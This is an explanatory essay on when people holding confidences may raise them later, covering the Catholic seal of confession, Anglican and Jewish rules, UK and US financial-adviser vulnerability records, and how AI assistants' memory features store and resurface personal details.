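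The rule used to be looser. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, discussed an abbot who learns in confession that his deputy's sin makes it dangerous to leave him in office. New Advent's *Question 11. The seal of confession* gives Aquinas's view that the abbot should urge the deputy to resign and, if he refuses, may remove him on some later occasion, as long as nobody could suspect why. Canon 984 doesn't allow such a removal today. According to Paths of Love's *Sacramental Confession and Turning Oneself In to Civil Authorities*, a Vatican decree of 1682 ruled out harmful uses of a confession even when they would spare the penitent a greater harm. Canon 984 makes no exception for consent, unlike the similar rule for lawyers.

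It is less clear whether a priest may make harmless use of what he hears in confession. In Canon Law Made Easy's *Can a Priest Ever Reveal What is Said in Confession? (Part II)* (2019), a columnist answers a student priest whose textbook included a hypothetical penitent who confesses that he has poisoned the wine for the next Mass. The textbook's author thought the priest could run away or say Mass and be poisoned, but couldn't change the wine, because that would reveal the penitent's plan. The columnist sensibly replies that priests move things around before Mass for many reasons, so nobody would make the connection.

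### Trying not to remember

The Penitentiary also forbids priests to deliberately recall a confession, and tells them to suppress the memory if it comes back on its own. This is unusual, and nearly the opposite of what a therapist does when she rereads her notes. Paths of Love points out that the Penitentiary gives no source for the duty.

No one can forget on command, and trying hard not to think about the £900 may well bring it to mind. The duty makes more sense as advice not to dwell on the theft. If the priest turns his mind to something else whenever he thinks of it, he is less likely to let it slip or to treat the man coldly. Silence alone isn't enough, because the man could still feel judged, as the patients did by staff who had read about their drug use.

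Sometimes a priest cannot bring up a confession with the penitent because he never knew who was speaking. Saunders, in *The Seal of the Confessional*, explains that churches put screens in confessionals to keep penitents anonymous. The Code still requires bishops to make sure that anyone who wants a fixed screen can use one.

### Why the rule covers the penitent too

The theological reason is that the priest hears a confession in God's place. Aquinas held that the priest knows the sin "not as man, but as God knows it", so when he later meets the penitent, he does not, as a man, know about it. The Penitentiary accepts that a priest could swear with a clear conscience that he doesn't know. Aquinas also argued that God hides the sins of people who repent, and that the priest should do the same.

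The Church believes that God set up the seal, so it doesn't think it has the power to make exceptions. The Penitentiary's Italian text says that the Church "declares" the duty of secrecy and doesn't "establish" it. The English translation on the Vatican's website reverses this, as Paths of Love points out.

The practical reason for the rule is that people will confess more freely. Aquinas listed this as a further advantage of secrecy, and John Paul warned that careless priests discourage people from coming. Both were probably thinking mostly of gossip, but the argument also applies to Monday's meeting. The man will see this priest at the baptism and at the church door every Sunday. If he thought the priest might take him aside each time and ask about the till, he might confess at another parish or stop going. Nobody in this literature has measured how many people would.

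The purpose of confession also makes bringing up a past disclosure less useful than it would be in medicine. A GP needs to know about a patient's past drinking because it can still affect the liver. In Catholic belief, absolution means the sin has already been forgiven, and a priest who mentions it later may seem to be saying that it hasn't.

The rule can still keep a priest from helping. The man may have lost his nerve about paying the money back, and a friendly question could help him. Aquinas's answer was that the priest should do what he can during the confession. On Saturday, the priest can talk through how to return the money without being caught, or ask, "Would you like me to check with you next week?" If the man says yes, the priest has permission to bring it up later. If the priest waits until Monday to ask, "May I bring up what you told me?", he has already alluded to the confession,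 and the man may find it hard to refuse someone who is about to baptise his daughter.

### Whether a penitent can give permission

The Penitentiary's Note is confusing about whether a priest may discuss a confession with the penitent. It allows this with the penitent's explicit permission, but concludes in the next sentence that the penitent has no power to release the priest from secrecy, because the duty comes from God.

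The simplest way to reconcile them is to separate talking to the penitent from telling anyone else. If the man allows the priest to ask him about the money, nobody new learns about the theft. His employer would learn about it if the priest explained everything at the man's request, and the Penitentiary holds that the man's permission isn't enough for that. *What is the Seal of Confession?* (2021) supports this limit on permission by citing canon 1550, which bars priests from testifying in church trials about a confession even when the penitent wants them to. This reading fits the Note, but it doesn't explain why permission should work in one case and not the other if God imposed both duties.

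Aquinas thought that when a penitent gives permission, the priest, who had known the sin only as God knows it, now knows it as a man too. He can then talk about it without breaking the seal, though he should still avoid causing scandal. But Aquinas was writing about permission to tell other people, which the Penitentiary appears to reject. William Lyndwood, a fifteenth-century English canon lawyer quoted in the Catholic Encyclopedia, took the narrower view that a priest must never reveal what he knows only through confession, but that the penitent can tell him again in some other way.

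Everyone accepts that last method, according to Canon Law Made Easy. If the man says on Monday, "I took £900 from work, and I'm scared to give it back," the priest has now heard about it in an ordinary conversation and can answer him.

It is harder if the man says only, "You know that thing I told you?" A letter in The Tablet's *Priests confused about confession* (2021) complains that priests get conflicting advice about this. One seminary textbook taught that a penitent who comes back to talk frees the priest to discuss the confession. Others think the new conversation is still under the seal, and some, stricter than the Penitentiary, think a priest should never discuss a confession afterwards, even if the penitent tries to. A cautious priest could say, "Tell me what you'd like to talk about," and respond to what he hears.

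Canon Law Made Easy suggests that Rome has deliberately not written detailed rules for how a penitent can give a priest permission to discuss a confession, because official rules would encourage priests to ask for it. In one of its invented examples, a priest offers to "help" a fifteen-year-old by telling her parents about the shoplifting she confessed. She doesn't want him to, but feels she has to agree. Other parishioners hear that he does this, and some of them stop coming to confession.

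### Spiritual direction

Some Catholics also meet regularly with a spiritual director, who may be a priest, a member of a religious order or a layperson, to talk about their prayers and how they are living. The Penitentiary describes this as entrusting one's "path of conversion and sanctification" to somebody. A director probably couldn't guide someone without going back to what they said last time. If the man had told his director about the theft, the director could reasonably ask a month later whether he had returned the money.

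The Penitentiary says the secrecy of spiritual direction is only "analogous" to the seal. This secrecy rests partly on the ordinary right to privacy, and the Note doesn't tell directors to forget what they hear or avoid mentioning it to the person who said it. But the secrecy does protect people from those with power over them. When the Church decides whether to admit a man to the priesthood, it may not ask his confessor or spiritual director for an opinion. Pope Francis complained in 2019 that some Catholic groups were using what people had confided to priests to make decisions about them. He called this "a sin against the dignity of the person who trusts the priest" (Holy See Press Office, 2019).

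A priest can be both confessor and spiritual director to the same man. He might hear about a theft in the same room in either role, but whether he can bring it up later depends on his role when he heard it. This illustrates Nissenbaum's point that a context isn't a location.

### Anglicans and other Protestants

Some Anglicans confess to a priest too. The Church of England's *Guidelines for the Professional Conduct of the Clergy* (2015) forbid the priest to "reveal or make known to any person" what a penitent confessed in order to receive absolution, even after the penitent has died. Penitents already know what they confessed, so this wording seems to be about telling other people. A priest who later mentioned a confession to the penitent might be tactless, but probably wouldn't be breaking the rule.

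The American Episcopal Book of Common Prayer says in *Concerning the Rite* that the content of a confession "is not normally a matter of subsequent discussion" and that its secrecy is "morally absolute". So the priest must never tell anyone else, and should usually not raise it with the penitent. This is easier to follow than the Catholic rule because it separates the two duties. But the priest has to decide what counts as an exception, and the penitent can't be sure beforehand that the priest won't bring the confession up with them.

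The Church of England also tells clergy to distinguish clearly between a confession and a pastoral conversation, and to make sure both people know which one they are having. If the man tells the vicar about the money over a cup of tea, that is a pastoral conversation, so the vicar should still keep it confidential but can ask about it next week. simontsays' *Submission to Working Group on the Seal of the Confessional* (2015) warns that the distinction is less clear in practice, especially in parishes where few people are used to formal confession. Someone who tells the vicar a secret in the vestry may not know which rules apply.

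Most other Protestant churches don't treat confession to a minister as a sacrament, although Lutherans keep a form of private confession. A Baptist or Methodist minister who hears about the theft therefore has to decide when to mention it, much as a GP does.

### "Remember your former deeds"

Jewish law has a rule about raising someone's past that doesn't depend on confession or clergy. It appears in the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, in a passage on wronging people with words. *Mishnayos Bava Metzia Perek 4 Mishnah 10* forbids asking a seller the price of something you don't intend to buy, telling a penitent, "Remember your earlier deeds," and telling the child of converts to remember what their ancestors did.

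In the Jewish rule, a penitent is anyone who has given up doing wrong. The rule binds his wife, boss and neighbours as much as his rabbi, however they found out. Even if the whole town knows about a theft, nobody may reproach the thief for it once he has repented. The rule protects a person who has changed, while the Catholic rule protects what someone said in confession.

The passage sits in a chapter about fraud in buying and selling, and scholars disagree about why it includes an insult to a penitent. Jacob Neusner considered the second and third examples "mere churlishness" rather than fraud. Daum (2006), in *Verbal Wronging*, argues that the three belong together because each involves harmful speech whose malice nobody can prove. The person asking the price can say he was thinking of buying, and the person mentioning the theft can say he meant well, so only God can judge them. Daum also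 considers the possibility that all three took place in the market, with a buyer bringing up a trader's past to get a better price.

The Talmud, a later collection of rabbinic discussion built around the Mishnah, treats wronging people with words as worse than cheating them. It bases this on a verse in Leviticus that forbids people to wrong one another and adds, "fear your God". The medieval commentator Rashi explains that God knows the speaker's hidden intention. The Talmud also compares humiliating someone in public to killing them. Daum thinks it puts more weight than the Mishnah does on the lasting harm that even careless words can do.

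These readings matter for a friend who wants to ask the man whether he has paid the money back. If the offence requires malice, as Daum believes it does in the Mishnah, a kind question is allowed. Under the Talmud's approach, the friend must also consider how the question will make the man feel. The malice test is useful because the friend can apply it before speaking, by asking himself honestly whether he wants to help the man or win an argument. But it is a poor test for anyone else to apply, and people easily convince themselves that they mean well.

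### Child abuse

The main objection to the seal is that it can shield people who abuse children. An abuser can confess and receive absolution, and the priest can't warn anyone. He can't even ask the abuser a week later whether the abuse has stopped.

Some governments require clergy to report abuse they hear about in confession. According to Paths of Love, Victoria passed such a law in September 2019, following South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. Queensland and Western Australia have since done the same. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and many states exempt confession. Washington State passed a law without that exemption in 2025, but a federal judge blocked the state from applying it to confession, and the state agreed not to do so.

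The Catholic Church replies that the seal never amounts to "connivance with evil", in the Holy See Press Office's words, and that people who stop trusting the seal will stop confessing. An American bishop quoted by Muth (2019) thinks even a slight chance that the state could force a priest to talk would deter people from confessing. If abusers stopped confessing, the law would produce few reports, and priests would lose their chance to persuade abusers to stop or turn themselves in. This is plausible, but neither side offers figures. The reply is also weak when a man keeps confessing the same abuse and committing it again, since persuasion has plainly failed.

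Churches disagree about whether a priest may require a penitent to report himself to the police. The Church of England's guidelines say he must do so when someone confesses a serious crime, such as abusing a child, and should withhold absolution if the penitent refuses. The Penitentiary forbids Catholic priests to make absolution depend on self-reporting, on the principle that nobody has to incriminate himself, though it requires sincere repentance and a firm intention to stop. Paths of Love, which generally defends the seal, argues that this ban goes too far, because going to the authorities may be the only convincing sign that some repeat offenders mean to stop. Anglicans haven't settled the question either. The Ecclesiastical Law Society's *The Report of the ELS Working Part on the Seal of Confession* (2023) records that its members were divided over reporting.

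According to Paths of Love, priests probably hear about abuse in confession mostly from victims. Abusers often make children feel guilty, so a girl might confess what her uncle does to her as if it were her own sin. The Penitentiary tells priests to explain to victims what their rights are and how to report the abuse. The priest can also ask her to tell him again outside the confessional, so that he is free to get help. But he has to explain and ask before she leaves. If she confesses on Saturday and is too frightened to agree, he may not ask her about it when he sees her after school on Monday.

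## Financial advisers: scheduled reviews and sparing clients from repeating themselves

If a client mentions something that could affect how they handle money, UK regulators expect the financial adviser to write it down, act on it, and check from time to time whether it is still true. This is almost the opposite of a Catholic priest's duty to try not to remember what he heard in confession.

Suppose a man told his financial adviser two years ago that he had been depressed since his wife died. He now wants to move £50,000 of his £80,000 savings into a fund that invests in start-ups, and he could lose most of the £50,000. The adviser still has her note about the depression and has to decide whether to mention it before they discuss the fund.

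The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm is careless. These circumstances include bereavement, mental illness, retirement and low savings, and records of them are called vulnerability data. The FCA estimated that 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020.

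Firms don't have to take any particular step in the guidance, but they must treat customers fairly. Since July 2023 they have also had to follow the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that the Personal Finance Society's *A practical guide to Consumer Duty in Personal Finance* (2022) summarises for advisers. The duty requires firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Under the FCA Handbook's *PRIN 2A.7 General*, that includes giving appropriate regard to the vulnerability of the particular customer.

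### What goes in the note

When the man first mentioned his depression, the adviser could have followed TEXAS, a routine that the FCA offers as an example. She would have thanked him, explained how she would use what he said, and asked for his explicit consent to record it (or checked that he didn't object, if she was relying on other legal grounds). Then she would have asked a few questions to understand his situation and pointed him to any other help he might need.

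The adviser's explanation matters most two years later. If she said, "I'll make a note so that we don't rush any big decisions, and I'll ask how you are at our yearly review," the client knows why she made the note and when she will next bring it up.

In March 2026 the FCA issued a joint statement on vulnerability data with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law (FCA, 2026). The table's left column lists principles from that law, and the right column applies them to this man.

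| Principle | What it means for the note |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | He knows that the note exists and what it is for |
| Purpose limitation | The adviser uses it to support him, and doesn't reuse it for something unrelated |
| Data minimisation | "Low since his wife's death" may be enough, without his medication or how she died |
| Accuracy | She dates the note, keeps her opinions separate from what he said, and checks whether it is still true |
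| Storage limitation | She deletes it when it no longer serves its purpose |

The FCA also lets firms record the support a customer wants instead of the reason for it. The note could read, "Wants a written summary after each meeting and a week before deciding anything." A colleague could act on this without learning about the depression. The note still legally counts as health data if anyone could work out from it that the client has been ill. But a colleague who doesn't know the reason can't tell when the client no longer needs the extra week.

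Firms can record health information without consent when that is necessary to protect the finances of an adult at economic risk and, for example, asking for consent would undermine the protection. So a client who says "please don't write that down" can't be completely sure the adviser won't.

### The start-up fund

The note is somewhat relevant to the fund. The FCA warns that people under stress often become more reckless or careless about risk. It suggests firms might give customers extra time to decide after a life event, and one of its examples is someone with a life insurance payout to invest. If the £50,000 came from his wife's policy, the example fits him closely. But two years have passed, and many people who aren't depressed want to invest in start-ups.

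The adviser could choose not to mention the note and rely on the questions she would ask anyone. UK rules on investment advice require her to find out what the client wants the money for, whether he understands the risk and how much he can afford to lose. If losing £50,000 would mean selling his house, the fund is unsuitable however he feels. But the usual questions are less likely to show whether he will still want the fund in six months.

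If she used the note to steer him towards something safer without telling him, he could miss a suitable investment because of an illness he recovered from a year ago.

She could instead ask whether he still wants the precaution recorded in the note: "When you first came, you told me things had been hard since your wife died, and we agreed not to rush big decisions. Is that still how you'd like to do it, or should I change the note?" He can answer without describing his mental health. If he says he is fine and has been reading about the fund since last spring, she updates the note and advises him as she would any other client.

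If a client says he isn't sleeping and heard about the fund on Tuesday, his adviser can suggest that they first decide how much money he needs to keep safe and come back to the fund next month. The FCA praises an investment company that did something similar for a client who couldn't read or write. Staff met him over several weeks and broke his pension decision into small choices, such as whether he wanted a larger pension or a smaller one with some cash.

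The client may not want to discuss his health at all. The FCA expects staff to follow up when a customer briefly mentions something that could make them vulnerable, but says it may not be reasonable to keep asking someone who is clearly unwilling. The adviser can then stop asking about his health and still ask about the money.

She also doesn't have to stop him. IR Global's *The new FCA Consumer Duty* notes that firms aren't responsible for protecting customers from all foreseeable harm, since many investments carry a risk of loss. The FCA also tells firms to take reasonable steps to help a customer make a decision before treating him as unable to make it. A two-year-old note about depression is far from enough to show that he can't decide for himself.

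### Putting a date on it

All this would be easier if the adviser had asked about the note at a review last year. The joint statement describes a small wealth management firm that looks for signs of vulnerability when it takes on a client, then periodically reviews each client's circumstances to keep its records accurate. If a client shows signs of vulnerability, or mentions a change between reviews, the firm assesses the case and makes sure it offers only suitable products.

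Like the doctor in Sydney who refreshed every patient's file, an adviser who reviews every client doesn't have to explain why she is asking. She also doesn't have to wait until the man wants to buy something, when a question about his depression may sound like an objection to the purchase.

The FCA gives the example of an energy supplier whose staff, when a customer's difficulty is likely to be short-lived, agree a review date with the customer and put a reminder on the account. The FCA also suggests that firms ask customers who have disclosed a difficulty whether and when they would like to hear from the firm about it again. Asking takes little effort, and it could stop the adviser from booking the man's review for the week his wife died.

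But firms can also use a scheduled review as a reason to do nothing until then. One customer in the FCA's guidance told a debt management firm by letter that they had cancer, had given up work and were struggling to pay. The employee who received it did nothing. For six months, the firm kept collecting payments the customer couldn't afford, until the subject came up at the annual review.

### Having to say it again

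An adviser who works alone can read her own notes, but a bank has thousands of staff, so a bereaved customer may have to explain the death to the mortgage department, then to the credit card department, and again to whoever answers the phone next week.

Under FCA guidance, consumers shouldn't have to repeat information. According to UK Finance's *Customer vulnerability disclosures* (2026), a set of principles from the trade association for banks and lenders, the FCA sees repeated requests as a foreseeable harm. The reasoning is that disclosing the same circumstances several times can hurt a customer's mental wellbeing and make it harder to deal with the firm. Because the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, a bank that keeps asking, however kindly, may be breaking the rules.

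Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), which draws on interviews the FCA commissioned, describes Bridget, who is blind. Her financial firms often ask her to read out a reference number. They always adjust in the end, but she is frustrated that they never remember. Another customer, Malik, told his bank about his anxiety when his rent went up. The same employee now calls him every three weeks, and he likes never having to explain himself again.

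These are two of the 20 people interviewed, and their cases don't show how common repetition is or how much harm it does. Bridget's complaint is mostly about wasted time. A man who has to keep telling strangers that his wife is dead probably suffers more, but he may be less willing than Bridget to have every call handler know.

A central record only helps if staff read it. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) examines how seven banks and building societies handle bereavement and powers of attorney. Some had central systems that staff in almost every retail department could see, which spared customers from repeating sensitive information. At some firms, though, call handlers didn't check the system, so customers missed out on support. The women in New South Wales whose midwives hadn't read their files had the same problem.

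"Tell us once" services go further by passing the news to several firms. The joint statement cites one, set up by a trade association, that lets people tell a number of banks and building societies about a death at the same time. The man in this example could have used it when his wife died.

This kind of service works well for a death, which is permanent and which every bank needs to know about. Depression is harder because he may recover, leaving six firms with an outdated record. The FCA and ICO say firms sharing data should check that it is accurate, and firms receiving it should tell the customer where it came from. He would still have to notice the mistake and get all six firms to fix it.

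Customers' expectations also limit how widely firms should share information. The FCA notes that someone with several products from one brand may expect all its staff to know their needs. The same person may not realise that another brand belongs to the same group, and may expect to contact it separately. This is close to Nissenbaum's test, since the FCA is asking what people expected when they shared the information.

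### From broker to lender

Suppose the man also applies for a new mortgage through a broker, who finds him a lender. He tells the broker about the depression because he finds long phone calls difficult. The lender would be easier to deal with if it knew this too.

Under UK Finance's voluntary principles, the broker should get his consent before telling the lender. Once he has the mortgage, the lender usually becomes responsible for supporting him. If he later applies to switch to a new deal through a broker, perhaps a different one, the broker should consider letting the lender know. The lender can then ask his permission to tell the broker what it already knows, and he only has to answer yes or no.

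UK Finance also wants lenders to reassure brokers that these disclosures are meant to support customers and "will not negatively impact applications or lending ...". A broker who doubts this may advise clients not to make them.

The reassurance is probably too broad. If the man has stopped working because he is depressed, the lender has to consider his lower income, whatever its policy on mental health. The broker could explain the difference to him: "They need to know what you earn. They don't need to know why it changed unless you want them to." The reassurance also covers only lending. UK Finance mentions that brokers may arrange life insurance or income protection for the same customer, and insurers can charge more because of someone's medical history. Research cited in the FCA's guidance found that insurers had turned down 3 million disabled people or charged them extra.

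A lender can also penalise people unintentionally. In one case in the joint statement, a lender compared its rejected applications with the support needs applicants had mentioned, and found that its system was automatically declining a high proportion of people with mobility needs. The cause was a rule about applicants who lived mainly on benefits, and the lender reviewed the rule. Those applicants had some reason to fear applying, but the lender found the problem only because it had recorded their needs.

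### The American rules

American rules also require firms to update client records, but the records are mostly about money. Under Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a brokerage that recommends investments to someone must send them a copy of their account record at least every three years and ask them to correct it. The record includes employment, income, net worth and investment objectives, but has no entry for bereavement or illness. The man could return it without corrections, and his broker would learn nothing about his depression.

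But if he has told the broker, the broker can't ignore it. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to recommend only what they reasonably believe is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile, which includes age, risk tolerance and "any other information" the customer discloses. The rule applies when the broker makes a recommendation and doesn't by itself require the broker to keep checking on him. Registered investment advisers, who are under a different law, owe a continuing duty to clients they advise on an ongoing basis. How often they need to update a client's profile depends on the circumstances, including whether they know of an event that may have made it out of date.

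FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerages, also requires them under Rule 4512 to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult they may contact about the customer's account. The brokerage can speak to this person if, for instance, it suspects financial exploitation or needs to confirm the customer's health. The customer may decline to name anyone. The rule lets people decide while they are well who may hear about them later, but it only covers talking to someone else and doesn't help the broker raise the subject with the customer. The contact also needs updating, since a widowed customer may well have named the spouse who died.

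### Why clients keep quiet

Most vulnerable customers do not tell financial firms about their circumstances. Critical Research surveyed 1,500 UK adults in March and April 2024, about 1,000 of them in vulnerable circumstances. Of that vulnerable group, 42% had told a provider, and a quarter said they felt uncomfortable explaining their situation to one. The survey covered banks, insurers and other providers as well as advisers, and people may find it easier to talk to an adviser they have known for years.

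The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025) lists the main reasons for not disclosing:

- embarrassment (37%)
- not wanting different treatment (24%)
- fear of getting a worse deal (23%)
- not knowing that the firm would help (19%)
- security concerns (16%)

The press release attributes these reasons to vulnerable customers generally, but Critical Research put the question only to people who felt uncomfortable. Others had simpler reasons. One woman hadn't mentioned her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them".

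A man named Isaac hadn't told his bank about his gambling addiction because he assumed the bank would just stop him from gambling, and he didn't want to deal with the addiction that way. The widower might similarly hide a relapse if he thinks his adviser will refuse to arrange the fund. She could tell him beforehand that the most likely result is a delay.

To encourage disclosure, the FCA points out that most people who disclosed had a good experience. Of those who told a provider, 74% said the provider asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. But people are more likely to disclose when they expect it to help, so these figures may overstate how well disclosure would go for everyone else. Writing for a mental health charity, Lees (2025) says in *Key takeaways from the FCA's vulnerability review* that stigma and worry about how firms will use the information still put people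 off.

Investment firms seem to identify few of their vulnerable clients. In a 2023/24 FCA survey of firms with retail clients, 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbroking firms hadn't identified a single vulnerable customer. Sanderson's *Viewing Consumer Duty through the vulnerability lens* reports that firms told the FCA about 1% of their retail investment clients were vulnerable. These clients are probably richer than average, but the FCA notes that people who take advice on investments and pensions also tend to be older, so poor health should be common among them. When advisers wrongly stay silent, it may often be because they never asked and so have nothing to bring up.

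### Labels and sales

One criticism of recording vulnerability is that it labels people. Someone who reads "vulnerable: depression" may talk to the man as if he were fragile or assume he can't understand a start-up fund. UK Finance (2019) warned the FCA that customers were reluctant to let firms record their vulnerabilities, and its 2026 principles say the word itself can discourage disclosure. The FCA advises firms not to use it with customers. The Consumer Duty Alliance's *Good Practice Guidance & Checklist* tells advisers to look for additional needs and meet them.

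Changing the word does little if the record still reads like a diagnosis. As with a GP's notes on drinking, dating the record is a better safeguard, especially if it also includes what he asked for.

Some firms now infer labels for customers from their data, instead of relying on what customers disclose. The joint statement mentions a firm that analysed customers' transactions and chat messages to give them a vulnerability score, which it used to adjust their support. A customer who doesn't know about the score can't correct it. Firms must tell people about significant decisions made entirely by computer, and let them challenge the decision or ask for a human to step in, but a score that only changes how staff handle a call might not count as one.

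The other criticism is that firms could use vulnerability data to sell things. A list of recently widowed customers with insurance payouts would be valuable to a sales team. The FCA says a business model that intentionally exploits vulnerable customers would clearly breach its principles. The joint statement also says marketing aimed at vulnerable people may require a data protection impact assessment, in which a firm identifies the risks beforehand and works out how to reduce them. But the firm does this assessment itself, and a widower who gets a sales call is unlikely to find out why he got it.

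An honest adviser can have a conflict of interest too. If she earns a percentage of the money she manages for him, and investing in the start-up fund would reduce that money by £50,000, she has a financial reason to decide that he isn't ready. If the fund pays her a fee, she has a reason to decide that he has recovered. She should tell him how each choice affects her pay and whether the note is part of her reason for suggesting that he wait, so that he can disagree or ask another adviser.

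## AI assistants: what their makers let them store and mention

Many AI assistants now keep notes on their users, much as financial advisers keep notes on clients. A good adviser tells clients what a note is for and when she will ask about it again. An assistant often saves a note without discussing this, because its maker already set most of the terms when it designed the memory and chose which settings to offer.

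Suppose that in March a woman asks an assistant to help her write to her manager about taking two weeks off. She explains that her husband has left and that she has started treatment for depression. In October she asks the same assistant to plan a weekend away. It could suggest somewhere quiet because of the depression, with or without saying why. It could also suggest a hotel for couples, because its notes left out that her husband had left.

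### How a remark in March reaches a chat in October

The language model that writes an assistant's replies doesn't retain a chat once it ends. It works from its training and the text it is given, which engineers call its context. Persistent memory is software around the model that saves text from old chats and puts some of it into the context of new ones. The software does this in four steps.

The first is extraction, in which a model picks out facts to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT did this during a chat by calling a tool named "bio", which saved a short statement about the user. Other systems go through old chats in the background. The woman's request could produce "User has depression", "User's husband has left", both or neither.

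The second step is storing the notes, which may be a list of statements, a running summary or a set of short files on different topics. The user can usually edit them, and some systems also revise them automatically.

The third is retrieval, which works in two main ways. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory that summarises the user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new chat outside a project. The model's context could then include her depression whether she asks about a weekend away or a spreadsheet. The other method is search. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searches past conversations and another that fetches recent ones. With this method, an old remark comes back only if a search finds it, and the user can see that a search took place.

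In the last step, the model writes its reply and can mention the note in its context, use it without mentioning it, or ignore it. Which it does depends on its training and on any instructions it has about memory.

A maker could set a rule at any of these steps. The rules in this table are illustrations:

| Step | What happens to the woman's remark | A rule that could act here |
| --- | --- | --- |
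| Extraction | The system saves it or doesn't | Save nothing about health unless she asks |
| Storage | The note stays, changes or goes | Delete notes about health after six months |
| Retrieval | The note enters the October chat or doesn't | Keep notes from work chats out of other chats |
| Reply | The assistant mentions it, uses it silently or ignores it | Don't bring up her health unless she does |

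Rules at the early steps are more reliable, because a model can't repeat a note it doesn't have. But they also remove the note's benefits. An assistant that doesn't know a user's husband has left her might suggest a hotel for couples. A rule about replies lets the assistant use that fact without mentioning it, but the model then has to judge correctly every time.

### OpenAI

When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it was a list of saved statements. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces the 2026 update, says that saving these statements relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and that they often went stale. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also drawn on the user's past chats. The 2026 version is more capable and revises its notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to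 Singapore in July 2026".

Financial advisers review their notes for the same reason, but they ask the client. Software can check the end date of a trip, but depression has no such date, so the system can only guess whether the woman has recovered unless she mentions it.

OpenAI's three aims for memory are to carry useful facts forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. The test it describes for the first aim rewards the model for correctly using a relevant fact about the user. OpenAI doesn't describe a test in which the best reply leaves out a remembered fact. But one of its examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again", so it recognises that users may not want a subject raised.

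Users can also give ChatGPT instructions about which topics to bring up and when, on a page that summarises what it remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, some users can select a remembered fact and choose "Don't mention this again". Despite its name, this option only "reduces future references" to the fact, and it doesn't delete the chat the fact came from. OpenAI doesn't specify whether ChatGPT may still use the fact without mentioning it, which is the covert use that Guo and colleagues object to.

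The summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT may draw on, so the woman might not find the remark there. To remove it completely, she would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she wrote it, and any copies in her files or connected apps. She could have avoided the problem by using a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories. Even when memory is off, OpenAI allows limited use of earlier context in rare, high-risk situations.

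ChatGPT can show users some of the information it used but didn't mention in a reply. A list of sources may appear below the reply, showing which old chat, file or email contributed to it. The user can open a source or mark it as irrelevant, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

### Health details in ChatGPT

OpenAI's position on health has shifted. In 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* said the company was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. *Your year with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, still says the company trains ChatGPT this way. But the current memory page says that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Both statements could be true if the training doesn't always work, but they would give the woman in March quite different expectations.

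In January 2026, OpenAI added a health tab to ChatGPT where users could upload medical records and connect fitness apps, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The tab had its own memories, which OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* would "never flow back into your non-Health chats".

The current version drops that separation. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says that US users who connect their records can now ask about them anywhere in ChatGPT. The records don't directly become memories, but conversations that use them can create memories for later chats. Chats from the earlier version remain in a separate project, and memories from that project aren't used outside it. Anyone else who wants this arrangement has to set up such a project. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, also says that health conversations can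 create memories.

In Nissenbaum's terms, the January version treated health as a separate context by default, and the current version leaves users to separate it again. There is a reasonable case for the change. One of OpenAI's examples is finding a restaurant that can accommodate an allergy, which ChatGPT couldn't do if the allergy were sealed in a health tab. Unprompted reminders can be useful too. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a user whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

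But a user who asks about vaccinations has already raised the subject of health. ChatGPT may also send users updates when it detects a new trend in their Apple Health data. The assistant then chooses both the subject and the moment, and an update that interests one person could upset someone recovering from an eating disorder. Users can change the permissions for health data, and one setting makes ChatGPT always ask first, but it isn't the default.

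### Google

Google's Personal Intelligence lets its Gemini assistant use a person's emails, photos, searches, viewing history and past chats. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) is Google's account of the product, which was in trial in January 2026. No apps are connected by default, and users choose which to connect. Someone's emails and photos usually contain far more than the model can take in at once, so the system searches them and selects what seems relevant to each request.

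Much of this material isn't a disclosure in the ordinary sense, because the user never told it to the assistant. Even if the woman never mentioned her depression to Gemini, it might find an email confirming an appointment at a clinic. If Gemini then brought up her depression, she might be more startled than if she had told Gemini about it herself.

Under Google's rule, Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if the user asks. The rule covers what Gemini brings up, regardless of what it can access. If followed, it would stop Gemini from suggesting a restful weekend because of the clinic's email. But "aims to" isn't a guarantee, and because the rule is about assumptions, it is less clear what Gemini should do with a health problem the woman stated outright in an earlier chat.

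Venkatachary is unusually open about the product's faults. The model sometimes gives too much weight to one fact, such as by planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. It also mixes people up, and may infer that someone loves heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for a brother. It sometimes misses corrections, so a user who says they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

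The most painful example is a suggestion to book an anniversary dinner with a partner the user is no longer with. Google explains that the model won't always have information about a divorce or a death in the family. A rule about sensitive subjects wouldn't prevent this, because the model has no information showing that the subject is sensitive. Collecting less information wouldn't help either, because the model has the wedding date but is missing the news that the marriage ended. People are much more likely to have emails about a wedding than about the end of a marriage.

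### Anthropic

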